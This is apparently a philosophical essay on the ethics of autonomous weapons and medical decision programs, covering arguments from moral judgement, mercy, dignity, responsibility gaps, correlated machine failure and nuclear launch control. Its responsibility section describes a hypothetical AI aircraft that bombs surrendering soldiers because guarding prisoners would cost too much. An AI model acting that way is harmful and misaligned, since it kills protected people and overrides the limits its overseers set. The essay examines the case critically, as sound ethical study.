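### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, approach the question from the killer's side. Their argument has two steps. The first concerns whether a machine could make moral judgements at all:

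1. To make moral judgements, a machine would need moral judgement in the form of rules.
2. No set of rules can capture moral judgement.
3. A machine therefore cannot make moral judgements.

The second premise comes from philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that however carefully someone wrote a moral code, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong. For example, a rule against firing at unarmed people needs an exception for an unarmed man driving a truck full of explosives towards a crowd. That exception needs its own exception for when the driver is a hostage and the soldiers have time to stop the truck some other way. People seem to handle such cases without a complete list of exceptions.

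Danaher's *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) finds both premises uncertain. The first overlooks machine learning, in which a program works out patterns from many examples without anyone having to write down the rules. This objection has become harder to dismiss since 2015, because machine learning is now the usual way to build capable AI systems. Danaher also mentions the possibility of copying a human brain in software, and he warns that claims about what AI could never do have often turned out false.

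But the second step in Purves and colleagues' argument is that a machine may give the same answers as a thoughtful person without judging anything. Suppose that a robot always fires at the right people. Most philosophers think that acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, and perhaps consciousness. If the robot has none of these, it isn't acting for any reason, so it can't be firing for a good one.

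To show why a soldier's motives might matter, Purves and colleagues imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. A state populated mostly by that group invades his country, so he joins the army. He kills only enemy soldiers and obeys every rule, but he kills out of hatred. Most people would feel that something is morally wrong with what he does, even though a soldier with better motives could have killed the same people. Purves and colleagues also imagine a sociopath in uniform who obeys the rules but is unmoved by the fact that his targets are human, and they think a robot resembles him.

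Armies already contain some sociopaths, which might seem to undermine the argument. Purves and colleagues reply that failing to screen out a few sociopaths is different from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them to war. Deploying robots on a large scale would be closer to such a policy.

The difficulty is that a robot has no bad reasons either, as Purves and Jenkins accept in their later paper with Skerker. It feels no hatred and wants no revenge. If most soldiers killed from motives like the racist's, a concern for motives would favour replacing them with robots. Skerker and colleagues respond that what matters is whether a killer is *able* to act for moral reasons, even if he doesn't. This answers the objection about hateful soldiers, but it gives up much of what made the example convincing, because the racist is able to act for moral reasons and people are troubled that he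 doesn't.

It also isn't obvious that the racist soldier's motives wrong his victims. They show that he is a bad man, and his army would have good reason to get rid of him. But the man beside him, who was only defending his country, would have killed the same enemy soldier.

### How much a better record can outweigh

Danaher asks readers to compare a soldier with sound moral judgement, who picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow or misreads what he sees, with a robot that has no moral judgement but picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues distinguish moral mistakes from mistakes about the facts, such as taking a camera for a gun, and mistakes in carrying out a decision, such as firing too late. A robot could therefore make far fewer mistakes of fact and execution than a soldier and still be incapable of moral judgement.

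If the soldier and the robot each fired at 100 people, the soldier would wrongly attack 15 more than the robot. Sparrow would object to the comparison. He points out that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse himself by saying that other soldiers usually kill three. He is right about that soldier, but a commander who has to send either the soldier or the robot is in a different position, because she is choosing between two risks to the same civilians.

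Purves and colleagues describe their objection as a strong reason against letting machines make life-and-death decisions, but one that a good enough record could outweigh. They say an intelligent landmine that could tell soldiers from children would face an objection that ordinary mines do not, because it would be choosing whom to kill. They think it would still be an improvement, though, because it would spare children. Their claim is much weaker than Heyns's suggestion that nothing could justify such weapons, and easier to believe.

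A driverless car, like an autonomous weapon, cannot act for moral reasons, so the argument against the weapon seems to apply to the car whenever an accident forces a choice between two people. Purves and colleagues accept that it may. But the main benefit of a driverless car is that it detects more and reacts faster than a human driver, which has little to do with moral judgement. It also seldom has to choose who gets hurt, whereas an autonomous weapon does so every time it is used as intended. This is a difference of degree, so anyone who thinks the safety record of driverless cars outweighs the objection has to consider whether a weapon's record could do so too.

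### The chance of mercy

While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell later wrote that he had come to shoot at fascists, but he didn't shoot this man, partly because holding up his trousers made him look too much like a fellow creature.

*Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support*, published in The Strategy Bridge, says that people feel mercy and compassion, so they can choose not to kill even when killing is permissible. The mercy argument is that machines would never make that choice. Heyns accepts that soldiers are capable of depravity but fears that machines built to meet the minimum standard would never exceed it.

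If Orwell had fired, though, he would not have wronged the man, because nobody has a right to mercy. It is therefore hard to argue that a robot wrongs its target by lacking mercy. A defender could reply that the target has a right to face someone *capable* of mercy, even if that person shows none. But an artillery crew several kilometres away could not have seen the man holding up his trousers, so this objection would apply to artillery as well as robots.

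The freedom that lets soldiers spare people also lets them treat people worse than the law allows. Mercy is also uneven, probably because soldiers feel it most for people who remind them of themselves. Designers could instead have a robot hold fire at anyone who posed no immediate threat. The robot would be following a rule rather than showing mercy, but it would always spare someone like the man Orwell chose not to shoot, who was holding up his trousers as he ran, whereas another soldier might have fired.

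An army might not write such a rule. The law allows soldiers to shoot him, and he may soon be back in his trench with a rifle, so commanders have a military reason to leave the rule out. The argument is more convincing as a prediction that they would do so than as a claim about what victims are owed. Some people survive wars because a soldier decides not to fire, and these exceptions might disappear if someone had to approve them in advance. Nobody knows how many more people would die as a result, or how many would survive because robots don't panic.

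### The religious statement of the principle

In June 2024, Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries that no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being. *Antiqua et Nova*, a document on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, repeats the principle. It says that weapons able to find and strike targets without direct human intervention cause grave ethical concern because they lack the human capacity for moral judgement.

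This view draws on the belief that human beings are made in the image of God, so their worth doesn't depend on how useful or dangerous they are. It also draws on an older concern with the person who kills. Skerker and colleagues note that Christian writers on war since Augustine have cared about the state of a soldier's will as well as about whom he attacks. A machine has no will, and improving its aim would not give it one, so the religious version explains more clearly than most secular ones why better performance would not answer the objection.

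People who don't share the theology need another reason to accept the principle, but many use similar language. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* concluded that fully autonomous weapons would undermine human dignity. The director of Stop Killer Robots gave the same warning in a statement that Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations issued before a treaty conference in Geneva in November 2026. Campaigners also say these weapons reduce people to "data points", but Lushenko (2025) noted in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* that nobody had tested whether this affects public support.

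### Whether "dignity" names anything separate

Critics complain that the word "dignity" is too vague to tell autonomous weapons apart from others. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons threaten human dignity no more than other weapons with similar effects. The robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey examined the arguments in 2019 and advised opponents of the weapons not to rely on dignity alone, since there are other strong objections.

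The laws of war make it hard to defend the claim that being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity. They permit weapons that leave people burned or, as Sparrow writes, "mangled and bleeding to death in the mud". If a quick death from a robot's bullet violates a person's dignity but a slow death from a shell fired by a human does not, dignity can't depend much on how the person dies. It must mean something narrower, such as that the decision to kill should be made by someone who understands what death is. Anyone who says this is making the argument from respect, and would do better to defend it directly than to appeal to dignity.

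Victims might also not want this kind of respect. Sparrow discusses the claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Civilians might prefer robots to soldiers for the same reason. He replies that such a preference is not real consent, because the attackers are in effect telling people to accept the robots or face something worse, and the people may have done nothing to bring either on themselves.

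He is right that the townspeople's preference doesn't justify the attack. A prisoner who chooses a flogging over ten more years in a cell has not made flogging acceptable. But if the attack will happen anyway, it seems strange to expose the townspeople to more danger out of respect for them. The dignity view is more plausible for enemy soldiers, who have less reason to welcome an accurate robot because it may be more likely to kill them, though even they might prefer it if it were better at recognising surrender.

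### If a machine could understand death

These arguments assume that machines don't understand what they are doing, and people's aversion seems to depend partly on the same assumption. If a machine had the understanding or feeling that the arguments require, most of them would no longer apply. Skerker and colleagues accept that a full moral agent could recognise its targets as people and that enemy soldiers could give it permission to kill them, but they doubt that a machine could ever feel anything, fear death or care about its own life. The Vatican's objection would probably still apply, because it distinguishes more sharply between persons and machines.

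Good behaviour would not prove that a machine had changed in this way. Skerker and colleagues imagine a robot that behaves exactly like a morally responsible person and still say that it would wrong the people it killed. So two robots could fire at the same soldier in the same circumstances, and only the one without an inner life would wrong him, though nobody could tell which one that was. Human killers' thoughts are also hidden, but we can at least assume that humans know what dying means.

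A machine that feared death and valued its own life could also be a victim. It would have much the same reasons as a person not to go to war, yet much of the appeal of robot soldiers is that commanders can sacrifice them. Purves and colleagues raise a different worry, that if a machine became an excellent moral judge, people might have to hand over all their moral decisions to it, not just those about killing.

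### Saving people and choosing among them

Most of these arguments are about killing. Heyns sets surgical and rescue robots apart because they don't decide to kill anyone. Nagel's principle concerns what we do to people intentionally, and a program's recommendation that Jason have an operation isn't intended to kill him, even if the operation might. The agreement between soldiers has no counterpart in a hospital, where a patient can consent to a machine making the decision. So the dignity view gives little support to the people who want Dr Jones to decide.

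Triage is a harder case. If there are two patients and one ventilator, somebody or something has to choose, and the patient who doesn't get it may die. Heyns writes that most moral and legal codes expect humans to decide when the result could be death "or other grave consequences", which would cover triage too. A patient could reasonably want the person who turns him down to understand what that means for him. But if doctors choose less well than a program would, leaving the choice to them may mean that another patient dies. Refusing to let a robot kill an enemy soldier carries no such risk when the soldier could safely be left alive.

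The mercy argument is even weaker when applied to rationing ventilators. A soldier who spares an enemy often takes nothing from anyone else, but a doctor who bends the rules out of pity for the patient in front of her deprives someone else of a ventilator, perhaps someone she has never met.

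## The view that someone must be answerable

If a patient dies after a doctor gives the last ventilator to someone else, the family can ask the doctor why. They can complain to the hospital, and they may be able to sue if the doctor was careless. On the accountability view, a person must be able to answer in this way for any decision to kill someone or let them die. A supporter of this view need not care whether CompNet understands what a death is, as long as somebody can answer for the missile strike.

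People who hold this view worry that a machine could cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### Why machines that learn are a problem

The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they controlled. To have control, they must have known the relevant facts and been free to act differently. With ordinary products, it is usually clear who had control. If a man burns down his house with a candle that worked normally, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle exploded, the manufacturer is responsible.

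A machine that keeps learning after purchase fits neither case. Matthias imagines a robot pet that discovers that galloping saves its battery, gallops around the flat and injures a child. The parents didn't tell it to gallop, and the manufacturer didn't program it to. It isn't exactly defective either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to improve. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

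Another of his examples, a program that checks for lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, is less convincing. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm. That may be right, but somebody chose that trade-off and could explain it to a frightened patient. The designers influenced how many patients would get false alarms, even though they could not predict which ones. Matthias says such statistics don't help decide who is responsible, because they don't guarantee that a machine will avoid a particular error. Many of his critics disagree on this point.

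### One killing and three suspects

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible for a war crime committed by a machine. He imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly surrendering. The aircraft is working properly and has read the situation correctly. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial, so Sparrow looks for someone to try in the pilot's place.

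Sparrow begins with the programmers. Blaming them would be fair if they had been careless, but they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may come to make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

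Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a bombardment accepts that some shells may land in the wrong place. Sparrow agrees that this works for existing weapons. But the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less the officer's orders determine what it does. He thinks at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for the weapon's choices.

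The only remaining candidate to hold answerable is the machine. Sparrow argues that we can punish something only if it can suffer in such a way that we would owe it an apology if it turned out to be innocent. Otherwise, damaging a robot or switching it off would not be punishment. If a machine could suffer like that, it would be a person, and an army that sent it to war would be risking a soldier's life after all.

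Sparrow thinks these weapons would be in the same position as child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so the officer who arms them doesn't control whom they shoot, but they don't understand killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. His argument is roughly this:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon has enough autonomy, its programmers and commander cannot fairly answer for its choices, and the machine cannot answer for them at all.
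3. Armies may therefore not use such weapons.

Sparrow has two reasons for the first premise. One is that respect for the people killed requires someone to accept responsibility. Killing them without this treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died. The other is that the laws of war would lose much of their force if courts had nobody to prosecute. He accepts that every war includes some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody to blame.

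*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the argument as incoherent because it assumes that a machine could really make decisions without being responsible for them. Child soldiers seem to show that this is possible, but they also weaken Sparrow's second premise. If a warlord gives a child a rifle and the child shoots a villager, few people would say that the warlord has nothing to answer for.

### What the families could ask for

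The families of the dead soldiers might want several things, and it may be possible to give them only some of them. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate the kinds of responsibility that Matthias and Sparrow tend to treat as one.

Blame, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call culpability, requires that someone did wrong and had no good excuse. The duty to explain requires less, because a person can have it without having done anything wrong. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to explain a diagnosis to her patient. Officials also owe the public explanations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention American states that automated decisions about welfare benefits, where private contractors could not or would not say why their systems had failed.

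People also have a duty to prevent harm, both before anything goes wrong and afterwards, so that it doesn't happen again. An engineer fails in this duty if she thinks her only job is to make the product work. A soldier may fail in it because nobody has trained him to use a new weapon lawfully. Finally, somebody may have to pay compensation, which the law can require even of people who did nothing wrong.

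Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that these problems predate learning machines. If a partly automated car crashes, the driver, the manufacturer, several software companies and a regulator may all have contributed, and each may have a reasonable excuse. Large organisations have long caused harm in this way, which is known as "the problem of many hands". AI makes the problem worse because it involves more contributors, and because even a system's designers may not understand why it did something.

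Sparrow's first premise is therefore ambiguous, because "answer for" can mean "explain" or "deserve punishment for". A commander may be able to explain what a weapon did but, if she didn't fully control it, may not deserve punishment. Sparrow's remarks about relatives support a right to an explanation at least as well as a right to see someone punished.

### Wanting a culprit when nobody deserves punishment

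Suppose the families receive an explanation and generous compensation, and the army redesigns the weapon. Many families would probably still want someone to go to prison. Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) cites experiments in which people punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender is. As robots take on more work, they will cause more of the harm that provokes this reaction, even if each robot is safer than the person it replaced. But a robot can't deserve punishment, and its makers may not have been reckless. Any remaining blame may be divided among a large team, leaving each member with little. Danaher calls this a retribution gap, because people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

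Danaher accepts that a strict believer in retribution has no complaint here, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He worries more that people will choose a scapegoat, or lose trust in courts that convict nobody. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation, although the vans belonged to a different company.

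Danaher doesn't conclude that people should avoid using robots. He suggests that the retribution gap could help those who want criminal law to focus less on retribution. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) applies a debunking argument to the intuitions behind the gap. If the argument succeeds, the families' wish to see someone punished is not evidence that anyone should be punished. The families would still have good reason to want an explanation.

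### Whom people blame in experiments

In practice, people seem to have little trouble finding someone or something to blame. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described to participants cars in which either a human or a machine drove and the other could step in to prevent an accident. When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both made mistakes, they blamed the human more.

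Lima and colleagues surveyed more than 3,500 people for *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021) and found that they also wanted to punish AI systems and robots for causing harm, although they did not think the machines had mental states. The respondents did not expect the punishment to deter anything or to satisfy the demand for retribution.

Some things that influence blame seem irrelevant to who deserves it. Danaher describes a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot less responsible if it explained what it was doing. Another study found that people held robots less responsible if the robots looked less human. Danaher warns that a manufacturer could make its robots look human so that customers blame the robot instead of the company.

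So the desire for a culprit may be satisfied more often than Danaher's argument suggests, but that makes his worry about scapegoats more serious. People may blame a human operator for a failure he could not have prevented. The experiments mostly measure first reactions to short stories about strangers. They can't show who deserves blame, and a bereaved family might find it much less satisfying to blame a robot.

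### The commander who knows the odds

The most direct reply to Sparrow is that the commander controls more than he thinks. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, discusses a drone that wrongly identifies surrendering soldiers as legitimate targets while following an order to patrol. He says that a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she could give such that:

1. if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
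2. if she didn't give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

By this definition, she does not control whether the drone bombs these particular soldiers, because in a slightly different situation it might have recognised the surrender. But she does control whether people in the area face a *risk* of wrongful attack, because they face it only if she sends the drone. Himmelreich argues that this is enough control to make her partly responsible, provided she really had the option not to send it.

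Suppose tests show that a drone makes an unlawful attack on one mission in 500, and a commander sends it on 1,000 missions. She should expect about two unlawful attacks, and if the missions are independent, there is about an 86% chance of at least one. She can't say afterwards that she had no idea this might happen. She didn't know which mission would go wrong, but an officer firing artillery doesn't know which shell will land on a house either.

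If the commander says she didn't know the risk, someone must still explain why the army was using a weapon without knowing how often it attacked the wrong people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think an adequately trained commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. Everyone would have a good excuse only if the army had tested the weapon thoroughly and still missed the fault. Such cases will occur, but far too few to support Sparrow's argument.

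Himmelreich's reply is better at showing who must explain a killing than who is to blame for it. A pilot who deliberately bombed surrendering soldiers would be guilty of murder, but a commander would not be if a well-tested drone she sent on a necessary mission did the same thing. If she took a reasonable risk, she deserves no blame at all. Himmelreich allows for this, since he thinks being responsible may sometimes mean only having to explain what she did and perhaps apologise. But Sparrow could fairly say that nobody has then answered for the killing itself.

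Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone could accept responsibility in advance, in return for the prestige of a senior post. It would then be fair to expect the office-holder to explain a death, and perhaps to resign over it, but she would not be guilty, just as a man who volunteers to serve his brother's prison sentence is still innocent. Danaher raises a similar concern about military command. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about them. Many people think the execution was unjust.

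Other writers doubt that machines pose a new problem. MacIntosh (2017) observes that people have always delegated tasks to agents they don't directly control, and that law and morality have well-developed ways of dealing with this. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that responsibility stays with people who use these systems to extend their own will. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing danger is that commanders will use machines as a pretext for giving up their responsibility to judge. If he is right, an army that accepts "the machine decided" as an excuse helps create the responsibility gap.

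### Whether a gap is always bad

Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that our existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with AI. Blame is only one of them. We also correct children and train animals without treating them as full moral agents. If a machine causes harm, we can ask its owners to justify using it and have its designers correct it.

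This is a good reply to Matthias's claim that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot cope. It is less effective against Sparrow, because correcting the machine that bombed the surrendering soldiers leaves their families with nobody to blame. Tigard and Sparrow may partly be disagreeing about which kind of responsibility must exist for there to be no gap.

In a later article, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues that a responsibility gap can sometimes be welcome when a choice is tragic, meaning that every option does serious moral harm. If a machine rationed ventilators, for example, doctors might be spared the guilt and the blame. The argument applies only to tragic choices, and bombing prisoners is not one, because an army can choose not to do it.

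Delegating even a tragic choice to a program still leaves someone responsible, because somebody has to set the program's priorities. If a patient dies, the family can reasonably ask who set them, and a hospital that answered "nobody" would be hiding the people who did.

### Fewer deaths, but some without a culprit

Suppose an army can fight a campaign with soldiers or with autonomous weapons. The soldiers would unlawfully kill 20 civilians, and in each case someone would be to blame. The weapons would unlawfully kill 8, 5 of them because an officer misused the weapon, but nobody would be to blame for the other 3. If Sparrow's first premise is an absolute rule and 3 cases in 8 are enough to break it, the army must send the soldiers, and 12 more civilians would die.

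That is hard to accept as a way of respecting civilians. Before the campaign starts, each of them has reason to prefer the weapons, since most people would rather survive than be killed and have someone go to prison for it. Sparrow's argument about respect explains what we owe to the dead and their families, but not why we should allow more people to die to provide it.

His point about enforcing the law is harder to dismiss. If officers learn that they can avoid blame by sending a machine, they may become careless, and the number of deaths may not stay at 8. But this is a reason to doubt the figures, and someone who holds the outcome view could agree with it. If the 8 already included the effects of carelessness, the argument would have no force.

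The example also makes soldiers seem more accountable than they may be, because a guilty soldier may never face trial. Many of the troops in the survey that Arkin cites did not agree that they would report a comrade for such a crime. Sparrow could reply that a murderer who escapes trial is still guilty, so the family could in principle hold somebody responsible. But that may not mean much to a family that never learns his name.

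Simpson and Müller's comparison with bridges implies that some people will die even if everyone takes reasonable precautions, and that nobody will be to blame for those deaths. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that this assumes we know what reasonable precautions are. Engineers have agreed standards for bridges, but it is much less clear how much testing a machine that learns needs. If technical experts set the standard, they may sincerely believe that nobody was at fault in cases where the public would disagree. Courts have faced this problem in medicine, and some have become less willing to let doctors decide what counts as negligence.

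Accountability could still matter a good deal without being an absolute requirement. If soldiers and weapons would kill the same number of civilians, having someone to hold responsible would be a good reason to send soldiers. It might be a good enough reason even if the weapons would kill slightly fewer, especially if nobody was sure of the figures, but I don't see how it could outweigh 12 lives.

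### Who should pay, and what payment leaves out

Under strict liability, the maker or owner of a machine pays for the harm it causes even if nobody was careless. Danaher thinks strict liability, together with rules that make one party liable for another's actions, could solve the problem of compensation. A public insurance fund could do the same. A victim's family would get compensation without having to prove that a programmer should have foreseen what the machine learned.

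But none of this makes anyone blameworthy, and it may produce fewer explanations. A family that has to prove carelessness can use the trial to find out what happened, but a company that must pay anyway may prefer to settle quickly and say little. A company that pays for every death has a reason to prevent them, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a rich company can treat the payments as a cost of doing business. Liability also doesn't apply to risky behaviour that happens not to hurt anyone.

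In war, the state is the obvious party to pay. International law makes states responsible for violations by their armed forces and can require them to pay compensation, and a state can't avoid this by using a robot. A government can also hold an inquiry and change its rules, so it could meet more of the families' demands than a company's insurer could. But it might not do so, because victims can seldom take a foreign state to court. In 1996, the United States agreed, without accepting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the *Vincennes* shot down their airliner.

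| What the families want | Strict liability for makers or owners | Responsibility of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to blame | No | No individual, though others can condemn the state |
| An explanation | Not by itself | Only if the government investigates and publishes the results |
| Compensation | Yes, if the payer can afford it | Yes in law, but difficult to enforce |
| Prevention | Partly, because deaths cost money | Partly, because the state can change its rules |

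People may not accept an institution as a substitute for a guilty person. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers to go to prison and were not satisfied when their companies paid fines. A state's payment is also odd because it comes from taxpayers, including those who opposed the war.

The accountability view applies to hospitals more easily than the dignity view does, because patients and their families want explanations too. If HealthComp decided to operate and Jason died, a manager could tell his parents that the program fails far less often than the available doctor. That would justify using HealthComp, but not explain why it recommended surgery for Jason. Dr Jones could at least tell them what he had been thinking, although people tend to overestimate how well they understand a human's decision. If the parents value that conversation,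 that is a reason to involve a doctor, but not necessarily to let him overrule a program that is right much more often.

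## The view that human control guards against unforeseen failure

A hospital could accept that HealthComp is right more often and still want Dr Jones to be able to overrule it. A 95% success rate is an average, so the 5% of cases that go wrong could happen one at a time or all in the same week. On the precaution view, a machine that makes fewer errors on average can still be the worse choice if people could not contain its failures.

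Machine failures are hard to contain, partly because copies of a program share its faults and can all fail in the same situation. An enemy who learns how to deceive one copy can deceive them all, whereas he might have to fool human crews one by one. Machines also act fast, so the harm may be done before anyone notices. Some actions, such as launching a ballistic missile, cannot be undone.

Supporters of this view care about outcomes, but they think average performance is a poor guide to the worst outcomes. They need not believe that letting a machine decide insults the victim or that someone must take the blame.

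### A thousand crews and one program

Suppose a country has 1,000 air defence posts, and sometimes all of them must judge the same unfamiliar situation. If human crews run the posts and each crew errs independently 2% of the time, about 20 crews will err in each situation. The number of crews that err will exceed 40 in fewer than one in 10,000 situations.

Now suppose one program runs all 1,000 posts and makes no errors except in 1% of situations, when a flaw makes every post err. It would average 10 errors per situation, half the crews' figure. But each situation would carry a 1% chance of 1,000 errors at once.

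| Who runs the posts | Expected errors per situation | Chance of no errors | Chance that most posts err at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent crews | 20 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| One program | 10 | 99% | 1% |
| Ten independent programs, 100 posts each | 10 | 90% | About 1 in 5 billion |

Whether the single program is worth the risk depends on how fast the harm grows with the number of errors. If one isolated error does 1 unit of harm, the crews cause 20 units per situation. If 1,000 simultaneous errors do *L* units, the program causes 0.01 × *L* on average, which is less than 20 when *L* is below 2,000. The program therefore causes less harm on average if 1,000 errors at once are less than twice as bad as 1,000 separate ones.

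In many uses, errors from a shared flaw are no worse than the same number of unrelated errors. If 1,000 clinics use the same program to examine moles and it misses a rare cancer, each error harms one patient. A thousand such errors in a month harm about as many people as a thousand spread over several years. A shared flaw can even be easier to fix, because one correction repairs every copy, while doctors with different bad habits need separate retraining.

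Air defence is different because the posts can cover for each other. If 20 of them miss an incoming raid, the others may still stop most of it, but if all 1,000 miss it, the country has no defence. If that were as bad as a million isolated errors, the program would on average cause as much harm per situation as 10,000 isolated errors, compared with 20 for the crews. If such a situation arose once a month, the chance of at least one total failure within ten years would be about 70%.

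In the last row of the table, ten programs built by separate teams keep the low average and almost eliminate the risk of total failure, without human crews. The danger in this example therefore comes from using copies of the same program rather than from using machines. But the programs must be independent, and teams that train them on the same data or buy the same sensors may build in the same flaw.

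A shared flaw is also easy to miss in testing. Over 50 test situations, the single program would make 50,000 decisions, and there is a 61% chance that every one would be correct. Those decisions would provide only 50 observations of whether the flaw appears, so a perfect record would be much weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

### The officer who doubted the alarm

People who want humans to control nuclear weapons often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, he was on duty on 26 September 1983 at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system that watched for missile launches. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very tense. Sweeney (2022) recounts in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* that the satellites reported one American missile,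 then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

Petrov, who often gets the credit for preventing a nuclear war, could not have launched a missile himself. His job was to monitor the satellite system and report up the chain of command, and experts disagree about what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack. The encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov* quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on Cold War nuclear strategy, who believed that Soviet leaders would have had only a couple of minutes to decide and would have retaliated.

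Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, disagrees. He points out that at least three more levels of command would have assessed the alarm, ending with the General Staff, and he thinks one of them would have recognised it as false. He also argues that the Soviet Union planned to launch only after nuclear explosions on its territory, rather than on a warning alone, so a mistaken General Staff would at most have raised the readiness of its forces.

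Podvig's account seems better supported, because it rests on how the Soviet system worked, while Blair's is a prediction about frightened leaders. If Podvig is right, Petrov made a good decision, but the main protection was a policy of waiting, which a machine could also follow. If Blair is right, the case still only partly supports human judgement, because Petrov would have been protecting the world from other people's panic.

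Petrov's story is also famous because he doubted a machine and turned out to be right. On the morning of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American radar operators detected a large group of aircraft approaching Hawaii. The officer who took their report assumed the planes were American and told them not to worry. People who argue for human control cite Petrov but not this officer, who also doubted an alarm and was wrong.

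In other cases, people failed to doubt when they should have. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, includes the *Vincennes* incident in a list of deadly mistakes involving automated systems with humans nominally in the loop. It says the ship's radar and fire-control system misidentified the Iranian airliner as a fighter. Arkin suspects the crew's own bias contributed. On either account, the crew did not prevent the error.

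The selection is even more severe with nuclear alarms, because if an officer had believed a false alarm and started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study his mistake. No country has suffered a nuclear attack since these warning systems came into use, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have been right every time so far. Petrov's success therefore can't show how well people distinguish real attacks from false alarms, though it does show that a person may think of something the programmers left out, such as how an enemy would probably start a war.

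### What governments have promised about nuclear launch

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

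Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said something similar. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements.

| State | What it has said humans will control |
|---|---|
| United States | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, "in all cases" (May 2026) |
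| Russia | Human judgement plays a decisive role in nuclear matters, with strict oversight by the highest leaders (2026) |
| China | The decision to use nuclear weapons (2024), and all relevant weapon systems (2025) |
| United Kingdom | Political control of its nuclear weapons, whatever AI its systems use (2022) |
| France | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use (2022, cited again in 2026) |
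| India | Decisions about nuclear weapons (February 2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

The two missing states are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

A promise that a human will make the final decision would still allow a program to detect the attack, assess it and recommend a response. The American and French statements also cover actions that *inform* the decision, but they don't specify how much of the analysis a person must do, so having someone read a summary written by a program might count.

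The governments have not agreed on what their terms mean. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds little clarity about how states define "human control" or even "human-in-the-loop". Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define the term. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association reported that the major nuclear-armed states were not discussing how to enforce the principle of human control.

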